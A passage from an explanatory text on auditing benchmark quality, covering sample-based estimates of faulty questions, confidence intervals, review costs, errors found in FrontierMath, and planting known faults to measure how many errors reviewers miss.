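4. The checks flagged 120 of about 160 faulty questions, so their recall is 75%.

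At half an hour per question, reading the sample takes 50 hours. Reading the other 900 questions would take another 450 hours and, if the estimate is right, remove at most 36 faults, or one for every 12.5 hours of work. Reviewing the flagged questions found one fault for every 50 minutes of work. A builder might reasonably stop after the sample and publish the 3.3% with the benchmark. Under PetroBench's published rule, specialists read only the flagged questions, which gives no way to calculate such a figure.

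The estimate is rough because the specialists found only four faulty questions in the 100 they read. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, so the 1,000 questions could include 11 to 99 faulty ones, and recall could be as high as 92% or as low as 55%. If the specialists read 400 questions and found 16 faulty, the range would narrow to about 23 to 64. Reading the extra 300 questions would take 150 hours, which may be worth it for a benchmark that companies will use to claim scores above 95%.

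A larger sample doesn't help with faults that reviewers fail to notice. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, before release. But when Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, had a random sample reviewed again, it found errors in about 1 problem in 20. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumes a rate of 10% to be safe.

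Both figures proved far too low. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on the page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The set had changed between the two reviews, and some of the errors in the 42% may not have been fatal. But if a third of the problems in the early sample were also fatally flawed, the mathematicians who reviewed them a second time found only about one in seven of the flawed problems. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, so a reviewer who follows the author's solution without working the problem independently can easily accept a mistake.

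A builder can measure how many faults reviewers miss by planting questions with known faults. Suppose the specialists in the example also receive 20 questions whose answer keys the builder has deliberately changed, and they notice 15 of them. They have caught 75% of the planted faults, so the estimate for the passed questions rises from 4% to 4% / 0.75 = 5.3%. As with planted duplicates, the result depends on how realistic the planted faults are, so errors found in earlier reviews are better than keys changed at random.
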